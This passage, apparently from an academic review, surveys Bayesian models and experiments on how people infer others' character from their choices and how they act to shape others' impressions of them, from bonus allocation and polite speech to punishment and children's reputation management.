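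This result is evidence against the idea that observers use only a few fixed types. It doesn't rule out the account by Story and colleagues, in which people use both a continuous scale and extreme categories. The characters were perfectly consistent and students saw them many times, which makes fine distinctions easier to learn.

In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. Most gave some weight to a stranger's points but about nine times as much to their own, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1. Their first predictions reflected this self-interest, so their prior about selfishness was fairly accurate. But they started with an inaccurate prior about envy and guilt, expecting others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the choosers on average minded being ahead more.

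### Trusting people and choosing partners

After the shock task, the 163 online participants could entrust up to ten cents to each agent. The researchers tripled the amount, and the good agent always returned half of the total while the bad agent returned a fifth. Each cent entrusted therefore brought back 1.5 cents from the good agent and 0.6 from the bad one. The main text of the 2018 paper reports that participants entrusted 7.15 cents to the good agent and 3.36 to the bad one, but its supplement gives 7.74 and 3.82. Participants had never seen either agent repay anyone, so they were predicting whether it would share money from its willingness to hurt someone.

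Participants who had learned about basketball skill entrusted slightly more money to the weak player than to the strong one. Ability doesn't seem to increase trust when it is irrelevant to what the person might do with the money.

Predicting someone's choices and forming an opinion of their character may be partly separate. Siegel, Estrada and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior*, gave the task to men in prison. Those who had seen or suffered more violence predicted the agents' choices as well as the others did, but rated the two agents' characters more similarly. They also entrusted less to the good agent and earned less as a result. Differences in the ratings statistically accounted for part of the link between violence and trust, but the study was correlational and can't establish causation. A model that represents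 an agent's character only by κ can't easily explain how two people could agree about κ but disagree about whether the agent is nice.

In an ordinary trust game, generous partners are also profitable, so players could learn whom to trust by tracking the money. In the drug study *DAT1 Polymorphism Determines L-DOPA Effects on Learning about Others' Prosociality*, 200 people played 20 rounds with either a generous or a selfish partner. By the ninth round, people were giving more to generous partners than to selfish ones. A simple model that learns from rewards described their behaviour well without reference to the partner's character.

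Researchers can separate generosity from profit only if partners differ in how much they have to give. Someone who gives $30 out of $100 is more profitable than someone who gives $15 out of $20, but less generous. Hackel, Doll and Amodio (2015), in *Instrumental learning of traits versus rewards*, found that people learned about both rewards and traits, but relied more on traits when they made choices in a new context. For example, when participants chose partners for a future cooperative task, they put more weight on the players' apparent traits than on how much the players had earned them, according to Medical Xpress' *Character traits outweigh material benefits in assessing value others bring us* (2015).

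People also distinguish between traits. In *Context-Dependent Learning in Social Interaction* (2022), participants "hired" other players for different kinds of task. The players' abilities and the money they offered varied independently from one kind of task to another. Participants chose players mostly for the ability that the task required, and less for the money or for overall ability. They applied what they had learned to new situations that called for similar traits, including choosing someone for emotional support.

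Loken, Hackel and Amodio (2018), in *The Importance of Interaction*, found that rewards affected people's choices beyond the traits they inferred, but only if they had interacted with the partners themselves rather than just watched. If Ruth fixes Maria's spreadsheet, Maria may therefore come to favour her partly because the help was welcome, while a colleague who only watched would rely more on what the help suggested about Ruth's character. In most experiments on inverse planning, participants only watch, as the colleague does.

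### How far people depart from Bayes' rule

In experiments with one or a few choices, people's average judgements often come very close to those of an ideal observer. People seem to depart further from the ideal observer in the shock task, where they treated good and bad agents differently although the evidence gave them no reason to. They differed mainly in how certain they were about each agent and how quickly they changed their minds, and their final estimates of κ were about equally accurate for both.

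Bayes' rule also doesn't specify how much an observer should expect someone to change. An observer who believes that bad people are more erratic than good people should update faster about the bad ones. The agents in most of the experiments never changed, so participants who believed this were wrong, but they could still have been following Bayes' rule. The model also fits a separate ω to each participant, so it can fit both fast and slow learners, which makes a good fit weak evidence that people learn at the right speed.

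Repeated choices are also a poor test of how people use their priors, because 50 choices will outweigh almost any prior. Horner and colleagues found that people neglected base rates when judging gifts from givers whose wealth they couldn't see. This neglect would be hard to detect in the shock task. However, an experiment with one choice per actor can't show whether people expect the actor to change.

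Long tasks may also make participants less likely to think about the agent's mind. *Learning from other minds*, a review of models that learn from rewards, argues that such models underestimate people, who can infer a lot about someone's mind from a single action. But after 20 rounds of the shock task, a participant could predict most choices just by remembering roughly how much money the agent wanted per shock. She would need to think about the agent's character only when asked to rate it.

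## The theory of the actor: choosing for the impression an action makes

Ruth and Tom have so far chosen as if nobody were judging them. But anyone who can infer character from choices can also predict what others will infer from her own. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* describes this as applying the ability to infer desires and beliefs to oneself, then giving the expected judgements a weight in one's own utility.

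Suppose Ruth doesn't care about Maria at all (λ = 0) but wants the head of department, who is watching, to think that she does. For each thing she could do, she simulates the posterior that he would hold afterwards, puts a value on it, and adds that value to her ordinary utility. She then chooses by the softmax rule as before. If she values each unit of his average estimate of her λ at δ (the Greek letter delta), her utility is

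U(a) = r − c + λb + δ × E[λ | a]

where E[λ | a] is his average estimate after he sees action a. In the worked example, a naive observer's estimate of Ruth's λ was 0.68 if she helped and 0.17 if she refused. Helping therefore gains her about 0.50δ in reputation and costs her 1, so she is more likely to help than to refuse once δ passes about 2. An equally uncaring Tom would also raise the estimate by about 0.50, from 0.32 to 0.83, but the repair costs him 3. He needs a δ of about 6.

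Larger sacrifices don't make a much better impression. A favour that required a sacrifice of 10 would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.93, a gain of only 0.43, so Ruth would need a δ above 23 to consider it worthwhile.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula for the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it, and a player who steals from one who splits takes everything. In the model, players want the audience to think they care little about money and a lot about fairness. The value of a player's reputation depends on the audience's average estimate of these concerns. It also grows with the pot, because the researchers assume that a choice reveals more about a player when more money is at stake. The model describes how viewers think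 players decide, which may differ from how players decide.

### A penalty for looking partial

Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments*, developed an earlier version to explain why people sometimes waste money to avoid dividing it unequally. A manager can give one employee $1,000 and the other $100, or give both the same smaller bonus. Without any concern for appearances, the manager's expected utility is

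EU_base(a) = Σ αᵢ E[rᵢ] − α_IA E[I]

Here rᵢ is employee i's bonus and αᵢ is the weight the manager puts on it. I is the inequity of the division, and α_IA is how much the manager dislikes inequity. If the employees are equally deserving, I is the difference between their bonuses. Otherwise, the model multiplies each bonus by the other employee's merit before taking the difference, so inequity is zero when the bonuses are proportional to merit.

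An observer, whom the researchers call the judge, starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the manager is partial. A partial manager values each dollar for the favourite at 6 and each dollar for the other employee at −6, while an impartial manager values both at 1. The judge works back from the division to the probability of partiality, and the manager subtracts a penalty proportional to it:

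EU(a) = EU_base(a) − α_PA P(partial | a)

The researchers fitted α_PA at 1,350. An impartial manager values each dollar at 1, so making observers certain that the manager is partial is as bad as destroying $1,350 of the employees' bonuses.

Suppose the equal option is $100 each, the employees are equally deserving, and everyone's α_IA is 1 (in the full model, the judge is unsure about α_IA). For an impartial manager, either unequal division has a base utility of 1,100 − 900 = 200, the same as the equal one. An impartial manager who didn't care about appearances would therefore choose each of the three options a third of the time: $1,000 for Alex, $1,000 for Josh, or $100 each. A partial manager would almost always give the $1,000 to the favourite, who is equally likely to be Alex or Josh.

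If Alex gets the $1,000, an outcome with probability 1/2 under partiality and 1/3 under impartiality, the judge concludes that there is a 60% chance the manager is partial. After an equal division, that chance is practically zero. The penalty for the unequal division is 0.6 × 1,350 = 810, which raises the probability that the manager gives both employees $100 from 33% to 85%. The equal division leaves one employee $900 poorer and makes nobody richer.

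Flipping a coin to decide who gets the $1,000 would avoid both the waste and the penalty, because a partial manager wouldn't leave the favourite's bonus to chance.

### The distance from a target belief

Ruth always gains from a higher estimate under the first formula, but people often want to make a more specific impression. A new manager may want to seem considerate without seeming easy to exploit. Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *Taking others for granted* (2025), therefore give the actor a target, which is a whole distribution of belief that she would like the observer to hold. In this report's notation, with r − c for the actor's own reward, her utility is

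U(a) = α(r − c) + λb − δ × D_KL[p(λ | a) ‖ ρ(λ)]

where α is the weight on her own reward, p(λ | a) is the observer's posterior and ρ(λ) is the target. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL[p ‖ ρ] = Σ p(λ) ln(p(λ) / ρ(λ))

It is zero when the observer believes exactly what the actor wants them to believe, and very large when the observer gives substantial probability to a possibility that the target belief almost rules out.

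Suppose Ruth wants the head of department to give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to her λ being 0, 0.5 and 1. If he started with equal probabilities, the divergence would be 0.10 after she helped and 1.30 after she refused. With α = 1, this difference of 1.19 would make her more likely to help than to refuse once δ passed 0.84. Tom would need a δ of about 4.0. These values aren't comparable with the earlier thresholds of 2 and 6, because δ now multiplies a different quantity.

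The follow-up paper, *Action understanding with presentational goals* (Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg), separates how much the actor cares about the observer's opinion from what she wants that opinion to be, so she can want an unflattering one. For instance, a child who likes an unpopular classmate may let the classmate have the better fruit in private but take it herself when other children are watching. She would not take it in front of them if she only wanted to seem kinder.

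### When the observer's opinion can't change or is already good

All these formulas compare the beliefs that different actions would produce. If every action would leave the observer with the same belief, the presentational term is constant and does not affect the choice. Btesh and colleagues use this to predict that actors try less hard to impress an observer whose mind is made up.

For example, suppose the head of department is 90% sure that Ruth's λ is 0.5 and divides the other 10% equally between 0 and 1. His estimate would be 0.52 if she helped and 0.44 if she refused. Under the first formula, δ would have to be about 12, rather than 2, to make the repair worthwhile. The same reasoning applies whether a fixed opinion is good or bad, so an actor should neglect both devoted admirers and determined critics.

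Btesh and colleagues also predict that actors put in less effort when the observer already approves of them. They reason that the divergence approaches zero as the observer's belief approaches the target, leaving little to gain. But an actor with a good reputation also has a lot to lose by refusing. The table shows how much better helping is for Ruth's image than refusing, before multiplying by δ.

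| Observer's prior for λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Difference in average λ | Difference in divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| Neutral: one third each | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Trusting: 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

If Ruth wants to minimise the divergence, she has about half as much reason to help in front of a trusting observer as in front of a neutral one. If she cares about the average estimate, she has at least as much reason, because refusing would lower a trusting observer's estimate from 0.80 to 0.38. That reason weakens only when the observer is nearly certain beforehand, as with priors of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, where the difference in average λ is 0.18.

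The prediction also depends on how kind Ruth wants to seem. If she wants the observer's probabilities to be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, the differences in divergence become 2.02 for the distrustful observer, 2.43 for the neutral one and 1.99 for the trusting one. An actor who wants to seem fairly kind therefore has less incentive to act kindly once people trust her, but the incentive weakens only slightly for one who wants to seem exceptionally kind.

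In the bonus example, a manager with a good reputation faces a smaller penalty for an unequal division. If the judge starts with a 10% suspicion of partiality, an unequal division raises it to 14%, and the penalty falls from 810 to 193. If the suspicion starts at 80%, perhaps because the manager has favoured someone before, the penalty is 1,157. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to give a friend the larger reward because observers already consider favouritism likely.

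### A missing term in the observer's update

There is a problem with how the 2025 paper calculates the observer's posterior. In this report's notation, its formula is

p(λ | a) ∝ exp(λb) × p(λ)

The softmax rule divides exp(U) for the chosen action by the sum of exp(U) over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. That sum depends on λ, because helpful actions are more attractive to a kind person than to an unkind one. The update should therefore include it, but the paper's appendix drops it as though it were the same for every λ.

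Without this term, an action that gives the other person nothing leaves the observer's belief unchanged, because exp(0) is 1. The observer would therefore think no less of Ruth if she refused to help. If either Ruth or Tom helped, the observer's estimate of that person's λ would rise to 0.93, since the cost no longer matters. The full rule gives almost the same results for a favour costing 10, because hardly anyone would do such a favour, so the missing sum is nearly the same for every λ. The shortened formula is a good approximation for very rare good deeds but not for everyday ones.

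The formula also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If the repair counted as preventing a loss, helping would give Maria 0 and refusing would give her −4. It would then leave the observer's opinion unchanged after help and lower it to 0.07 after a refusal. The full rule gives the same answer either way, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't affect which one an actor chooses.

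The researchers used the shortened formula in their experiment, where a computer-controlled character asks participants to deliver something on the way to work. The character sees only which of three roads they take and updates its belief about whether they are well-disposed (1), indifferent (0) or hostile (−1). If the three are equally likely at first and the participant puts a weight of 1 on arriving at work on time, the two rules give these average estimates:

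| Road | Value to the character | Estimate, printed formula | Estimate, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item certainly arrives | 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| The item may or may not arrive | 2 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| The item certainly doesn't arrive | 0 | 0.00 | −0.40 |

Under the printed formula, the character can be pleased or unmoved but never disappointed. Participants saw its facial expression change after their choices, so they could have learned that letting it down had no consequences for them.

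The omission also exaggerates the prediction about approval. With the original target for Ruth, the printed formula makes the advantage of helping 1.17 for the distrustful observer and 0.23 for the neutral one. For the trusting observer it is −0.23, so helping would damage Ruth's image, because the observer would come to think better of her than she wanted. Under the full rule, helping improves her image with all three observers. It would damage her image only if the observer already thought much better of her than she wanted, for example with priors of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95.

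The 2025 paper doesn't specify whether the researchers also dropped the term when fitting their model to participants' choices. The follow-up describes an observer who applies Bayes' rule to the actor's choice and allows for uncertainty about what the actor likes, which requires the full rule.

### Good behaviour that depends on an audience

The formulas agree on what happens when nobody is watching. The observer's belief stays the same whatever the actor does, so the presentational term drops out and only the actor's ordinary utility matters. Compare someone who cares about Maria but not about appearances with someone who cares only about appearances, under the formula with average λ:

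| Actor | Cost of 1, watched | Cost of 1, alone | Cost of 3, watched | Cost of 3, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, δ = 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| λ = 0, δ = 4 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 5% |

While someone is watching, the two actors are equally likely to help, whether the favour is easy or hard. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise suspect that someone who managed her image carefully enough would behave much like a good person. But they expect her good behaviour to disappear when she thinks nobody is looking or when observers could interpret her actions in several ways.

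The two actors can also behave differently under observation. If the repair were worth 8 to Maria instead of 4, the caring actor's chance of helping at a cost of 3 would rise from 27% to 73%. The image-seeker's would rise only to 40%, because Maria's needs affect the image-seeker only through what observers would infer. Suppose instead that Maria has already solved the problem, and the actor knows this but the observer doesn't. At a cost of 1, the caring actor's chance of helping falls to 27%, while the image-seeker's stays at 73%.

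People are often unsure whether anyone will find out what they did. If the image-seeker thinks there is an even chance that someone will, her expected gain in reputation is half what it would be if she were sure of being found out, and her chance of doing the easy favour is 50%.

People may also keep up appearances when they are alone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that an actor may want to think of herself as impartial, even if she isn't trying to signal anything to other people. If she is her own audience, leaving her alone in a room won't reveal how she would behave unobserved.

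### Polite speech

Choosing what to say can involve the same calculation. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, imagine that Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann what she thought of it. The poem deserves between zero and three hearts, and Bob has no idea how many. Ann can say that the poem was or wasn't one of four things: terrible, bad, good or amazing.

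Yoon and colleagues build up to Ann's choice in stages. They start with a listener who takes words literally. A simple speaker chooses words for this listener, balancing accuracy against making him feel good. The balance is φ (phi), which is 1 for someone who cares only about accuracy and 0 for someone who cares only about kindness. Bob assumes that Ann is this kind of speaker and works back from her words to both the quality of the poem and her φ. Ann anticipates this, and her utility for saying w is

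U(w) = ω_inf ln P(s | w) + ω_soc E[V(s) | w] + ω_pres ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

The first term is higher when Bob is more likely to guess the true rating s. In the second, V(s) is the value to Bob of deserving that rating. The third term, the presentational goal, is higher when Bob is more likely to infer the φ that Ann wants to project. C(w) is a penalty for using more words. The weights ω represent how much each goal matters to Ann.

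If Ann wants to seem honest, she should call the poem terrible, because nobody would say that to be kind. If she wants to seem kind, she should praise it extravagantly. If she wants to seem both, her best option is something like "it wasn't terrible". This rules out the worst rating but leaves the others mostly open, so Bob can infer that she cares about his feelings and about the truth.

Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the poem was bad and she wanted to be both, participants tended to choose phrases such as "it wasn't terrible". Only the full model reproduced this strong preference. It explained 97% of the variation in participants' choices, compared with 92% for a model without the presentational goal. A stricter comparison, which penalises models that could fit many different results, favoured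 the full model over the next best by a factor of at least 50,000.

The instructions never mentioned how Ann wanted to appear. The researchers inferred that goal, and its weight in each condition, from participants' answers. The weight was always substantial, between 0.44 and 0.62 out of a total of 1. This supports the idea that people expect speakers to manage impressions, although participants were choosing words for a fictional character and had no reputation of their own at stake.

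The model also implies that someone who wants to seem informative will be more negative than someone who is informative. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a group whose members all wanted to seem informative could become too critical.

### Punishment as a message about the punisher

A student who sees others in her dormitory cheating in an exam may wonder what people will think of her if she reports them. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, give a punisher the utility

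U(a) = α_self U_self + α_social U_social + α_target U_target + α_reputation P(impression | a)

The first three terms are the consequences for the punisher, for society and for the person punished, each multiplied by how much the punisher cares about it. The last term is the probability that the audience forms the impression the punisher wants. In the cases the paper examines, she wants the audience to think she is unselfish, meaning that her α_self is small.

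This desire can reverse the usual effect of incentives. Suppose punishing does 1 unit of social good, not counting the harm to the person punished. The audience thinks the punisher's α_self is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, but it is actually 2, so she is selfish.

| What the punisher gains by punishing | Chance she punishes, no concern for image | Chance she punishes, α_reputation = 10 |
|---|---|---|
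| −1 | 27% | 93% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 42% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% |

Observers learn nothing about the actor's selfishness when punishing costs her nothing, so her concern for her image has no effect on the second row. When punishing has a cost, an unselfish person is more likely to do it than a selfish one, which gives her a reason to punish because she wants to look unselfish. A small reward makes punishing look selfish, so she avoids punishing. If the reward is large, she punishes anyway, because the reward is worth more to her than looking unselfish.

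A greater burden would not similarly make Ruth more willing to repair the spreadsheet, unless her δ were very large. Her help is evidence of concern for Maria even when it is no burden, so a greater burden adds little to the impression. An actor has a reason to seek out burdens when she wants people to believe that burdens matter little to her.

Radkani and colleagues compared their model with experiments from three earlier papers. People punished strangers more often when a future partner could see them, and less often if they had already had a chance to help someone. They also punished less when offered a small payment than when offered nothing, but their willingness rose again when the payment was very large. The model reproduces all these patterns, although the researchers chose its settings by hand instead of fitting them to the data. They found no experiment that varied only the cost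 of punishing, which would have been a better test of the reversal.

In the model, people who have already helped have less reason to punish because they have already shown some unselfishness. In the example above, the audience's probability that a person is unselfish is 0.36 higher if she punishes at a cost of 1 than if she doesn't. If she has already done an equally revealing favour, the difference is 0.30.

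People in the same audience may also draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment, as they did in the later experiments by Radkani and colleagues. Doing nothing doesn't avoid this problem, because an authority that ignores an act people consider wrong looks biased in favour of whoever did it. A punisher whose audience disagrees about the act has to decide whose opinion matters more.

### One step ahead of a naive observer

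These models assume that the actor can predict the observer's reasoning. Ruth has to know what the head of department already thinks of her, what he knows about the effort the repair takes, and what he thinks she could have done instead. If he believes the repair takes all afternoon, she will get more credit than she deserves, and if he doesn't know who built the spreadsheet, she may worry about her refusal more than she needs to. Radkani and colleagues think people reserve such elaborate planning for new or important situations and rely on habits or rules of thumb the rest of the time.

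The actor in the 2025 paper also looks only one step ahead. If she minimises the divergence, uses the full rule and has a δ of 1.2, she will refuse a trusting observer more often than not when the favour has a cost of 1. The refusal damages the observer's trust, which gives her a reason to help next time. Someone who planned further ahead might keep helping to avoid the damage, or build up trust over months to exploit it once. Btesh and colleagues suggest extending the model so that the actor plans over time and can weigh a short-term loss against a later gain.

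In all these models, the actor expects a naive observer. Ruth assumes that the head of department will explain her help by her concern for Maria and how little she had to give up, and that he won't ask whether she helped because he was in the room. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a listener could reason about a speaker who is managing impressions, but they think this is unlikely in basic acts of politeness. If the head of department suspects Ruth's motive, he will give her less credit for helping than the 0.68 she expected.

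## Experiments on people who know they are being judged

People typically cooperate more in public laboratory games than in anonymous ones, according to *Why humans might help strangers*. This fits the idea that actors choose partly for the impression they make, but fear of retaliation would have the same effect. Models of impression management predict more specifically that an actor will accept a loss to prevent an unwelcome inference, will stop caring about the impression she makes when the observer's opinion can't change, and will care how she seems to have reached a decision as well as its outcome.

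### Wasting money to avoid looking partial

In the bonus experiments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, people recruited online read about two employees, Alex and Josh, who did the same job for the same salary. Company policy allowed bonuses of either $1,000 for one and $100 for the other, or the same amount for both. The equal amount varied between $0 and $1,100 across scenarios. In one group, 89 people said what they would do. In another, 104 people read what a colleague named Max had decided, then judged which employee Max liked better.

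When Alex and Josh had equally good work evaluations, over 75% of participants gave them $100 each rather than give either of them $1,000. Almost half gave both employees nothing when that was the only equal option, which wasted $1,100. A possible reason is that the judges took an unequal division as a strong sign of favouritism, even when the only alternative was to give nobody anything.

In a second experiment, 54 people could also flip a coin to decide who got the $1,000. When the equal bonus was $100 or less, participants no longer wasted money but flipped the coin, and a separate group of 158 judges saw no favouritism in this. One employee still ended up with $900 more than the other, so a dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain why participants would flip a coin but not choose an employee directly.

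The full model, which penalizes the actor for seeming partial, accounted for 97% of the variation in choices across the scenarios (R² = 0.97). A version without the penalty accounted for 82%. When the researchers fitted the models to half of the data and tested them on the other half, the full model accounted for 96% and the simpler one for 74%. The full model also had to predict the judges' ratings with the same settings, while the simpler one only had to match the choices.

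However, the simpler model was bound to do badly with the coin, because it uses only the difference between the final bonuses, which is $900 whether the actor flips a coin or picks a favourite. Someone who wanted Alex and Josh to have an equal chance would prefer the coin even if she didn't care what anyone thought of her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not test a model of such a person, but they cite earlier experiments in which people accepted unequal divisions that left themselves worse off and avoided those that could look like favouritism. Someone with a general dislike of inequality would avoid both.

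Participants also seemed to care about fairness for its own sake. When Alex had the better evaluation, most gave him the larger bonus. They did so more than 70% of the time even when they could have given both employees $1,000 or more, which would have left Josh at least $900 better off and Alex no worse off. The judges saw the least favouritism in equal bonuses, even though Alex deserved more, so participants wasted money on a division that made them look more partial. The full model can accommodate this because its actor also dislikes bonuses that are out of proportion to merit.

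The greatest weakness of these experiments is that nobody was watching the participants choose. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers never varied whether anyone would find out who had made them. A more direct test would have people hand out the same bonuses in secret and in public.

### A letter for someone who already trusts you

Btesh and colleagues did vary what the observer could see, and also what the observer already thought. They recruited 99 British and American adults to play someone on the way to a work meeting. A character asked them to deliver an item, such as a letter, to a friend in another village, and they chose one of four paths:

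| Path | The item | What the character can tell | Arrival at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arrives | That it will arrive | Very late, misses the meeting |
| B | Arrives | Nothing either way | Late, misses part of the meeting |
| C | Doesn't arrive | Nothing either way | Slightly late |
| D | Doesn't arrive | That it won't arrive | On time |

Paths B and C follow the same road, so the character can't tell them apart. An actor who cared only about the character's opinion would never take path B, because path C leaves the same impression and gets her to work earlier. Participants often took path B, which suggests many of them wanted the item to arrive whether or not they got the credit.

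The character's face showed how much it trusted the participant, meaning how strongly it believed the participant cared about delivering the item. Trust started out high, medium or low. The character's colour showed whether it changed its mind easily, rarely or never. Participants learned what the colours meant by playing ten practice weeks of five days each, in which they saw how their boss and the character reacted to every choice. In one of those weeks, the character was away and couldn't see what they did. They then faced each of the ten situations once more, without seeing the character's reaction, and the results come from these last ten choices.

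| Character | Share of items delivered |
|---|---|
| Trusts the participant | 50% |
| Neutral | 79% |
| Distrusts the participant | 77% |
| Changes its mind easily | 79% |
| Rarely changes its mind | 69% |
| Never changes its mind | 63% |

When the character was away, participants arrived at work much earlier. Their average lateness fell from 2.87 to 1.92 on a scale from 1 (on time) to 4 (very late).

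Participants did less for a character who already approved of them, for one whose opinion they couldn't change, and for one who couldn't see them. Btesh and colleagues had predicted the direction of all three results but had not preregistered the predictions. Someone who only wanted to help, or who followed a rule about doing what people ask, should have treated every character alike.

The shortened formula behind the character's reactions provides a simpler explanation for the effect of trust. Under this formula nothing could disappoint the character, so a trusting character's face stayed happy all week whatever the participant did. An unhappy character cheered up only if the participant took a road that might lead to a delivery. Participants who liked seeing happy faces and had learned the easiest way to get them would have delivered less to trusting characters, without thinking about anyone's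 beliefs. Btesh and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have taught participants which path went with which character. They also note that a face is an imprecise measure of trust, since you can trust someone and still be displeased with them.

The stakes were also imaginary, since everyone received £4.50 even if they chose to arrive late. The researchers measured self-interest by how satisfied the boss would be, and participants saw the boss's reaction during practice. They may therefore have been deciding whom to please rather than weighing their image against their own gain.

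The full model reached an r² of 0.62. This fell to 0.54 without the concern for whether the item arrived, and to 0.25 without the presentational goal. The drop to 0.25 is weaker evidence for that goal than it seems, because nothing in the reduced model depends on the character's opinion. It therefore has to predict the same behaviour towards all the characters, and even a crude rule such as "help the unhappy ones" could beat it.

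The participants also fell into two groups of almost equal size. In one, people did less for trusting characters but hardly cared how easily a character changed its mind, and the full model fitted them well (0.76). In the other, people responded to both traits and were most self-interested with a distrustful character whose mind never changed. The theory predicts that people will give up on an observer they can't win over, yet the model fitted this group poorly (0.22). The average effect of certainty therefore comes mostly from people whose behaviour the model doesn't explain well.

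### Agreeing without checking the cost

Observers sometimes see how an actor reached a decision. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) set out to explain why people care about each other's thoughts as well as their actions. The utility formula suggests one answer. Suppose Maria asks for a favour that is worth 4 to her and equally likely to cost the helper 1 or 3, and that her colleagues can look up the cost before they reply. A colleague with a λ of 1 would help at either cost, so she gains nothing by looking. A colleague with a λ of 0.5 would want to help only if the cost is 1, so her expected utility is 0 if she agrees without looking and 0.5 if she looks first.

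An immediate yes is therefore evidence of a high λ. It also gives Maria a better idea of what the colleague would do if a favour turned out to be hard. But the colleague with a λ of 0.5 can also say yes without looking, if the better impression is worth more to her than the 0.5 she loses. She will then sometimes do favours she would have refused if she had known how hard they were.

The speed of a decision can be revealing for a similar reason, if people take longer to choose between options that they value about equally. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012), 119 people read about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time. Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed in the wallets, and the worse character when both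 kept the money. They also thought Justin had been more certain, and this statistically accounted for the difference in their opinions of the two men. They did not take his speed for impulsiveness and, if anything, considered Nate more impulsive.

Every participant had read about both men, which made the difference in speed easy to notice. In a second experiment, each of 553 students read only one version of a story. Pamela, a struggling mother, works for a rich man who takes an unsettling interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she accepts or refuses after either three seconds or three days. Students thought worse of Pamela if she accepted quickly than if she accepted slowly. They thought only slightly better of her if she refused quickly than if she refused slowly, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence that a fast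 decision makes a bad choice look worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a good choice look better. Someone trying to impress observers by deciding quickly would need the second effect.

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people cooperate without calculating the cost in order to appear trustworthy. They measured calculation in one economic game by whether participants checked the exact cost of cooperating before deciding, and in another by how long participants spent considering the cost. In both games, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these uncalculating cooperators more than the calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

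This design addresses some of the rival explanations that the bonus experiments leave open. The two conditions differed in whether observers could learn how the participant had decided. Skipping the calculation saves the same mental effort whether or not anyone is watching, and a taste for fairness should be equally strong in both conditions.

In a later replication, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran online experiments with a planned 653 decision-makers in each condition. After each decision, an observer chose how much money to entrust to the decision-maker. Helpers who had not checked the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. If observers don't reliably reward uncalculating help, some actors may be overestimating how much it improves their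 image.

Engeler and Raihani had expected the same pattern among people who punished a wrongdoer at their own expense, but didn't find it. Not checking the cost went with greater trustworthiness only among people who decided not to punish. A person who hesitates to help is probably thinking of herself, but hesitation may be harder to interpret when the act hurts someone, because she may be thinking of the harm she is about to do.

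### Children who correct an adult's opinion

People also manage how competent they seem, starting at a young age. Earlier studies found that three-year-olds cheat more after hearing that they have a reputation for being smart, but these children may only have been trying to live up to what an adult had told them. In *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, Asaba and Gweon ran four experiments in which nobody mentioned a reputation, to test whether children can infer what someone thinks of them and then try to change it.

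The first experiment involved 70 three- and four-year-olds and a musical toy that a researcher secretly operated by remote control. Each child failed twice to start the toy in front of one adult, then succeeded twice in front of another. When asked which adult thought they could make the toy go, 74% of the children chose the one who had seen them succeed. When asked which adult to tell that they could make it go, 69% chose the one who had seen them fail. The children evidently kept track of who had seen what. They may not have cared about their image, though, since there was no point in telling the adult who already knew.

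The next experiment also gave children a reason to teach an adult something new. The adult, Anne, watched each child fail with one toy and never saw the other toy working. In one condition, she left just before the child succeeded with the first toy, and in the other she left just afterwards. While she was away, the child also succeeded with the second toy, and then chose one toy to show her. The second toy was better for teaching Anne, while the first was better for correcting her opinion of the child, but only if she had missed the child's success with it.

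| Sample | Chose the first toy, Anne missed the success | Chose the first toy, Anne saw the success |
|---|---|---|
| 70 children aged 3 to 5 | 55% | 28% |
| 100 children aged 3 and 4 | 54% | 29% |

A learned association between success and praise can't easily explain this result, because the child could expect praise for showing either toy. A general wish to do something impressive in front of adults can't explain it either, because that would also apply to both toys. Asaba and Gweon concede, however, that a child needed to know only whether Anne had seen the success, which is simpler than understanding that Anne now held a false belief about the child's ability.

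Their other experiments tested whether children understand more than this, with weaker results. In one, Anne already knew how both toys worked, so the children had nothing to teach her. They chose which toy a researcher would tell her they had mastered, and the best choice was the one she had seen them fail with. In the first sample, 22 of 32 children chose it, but in a replication only 31 of 50 did, which was not reliably more than half.

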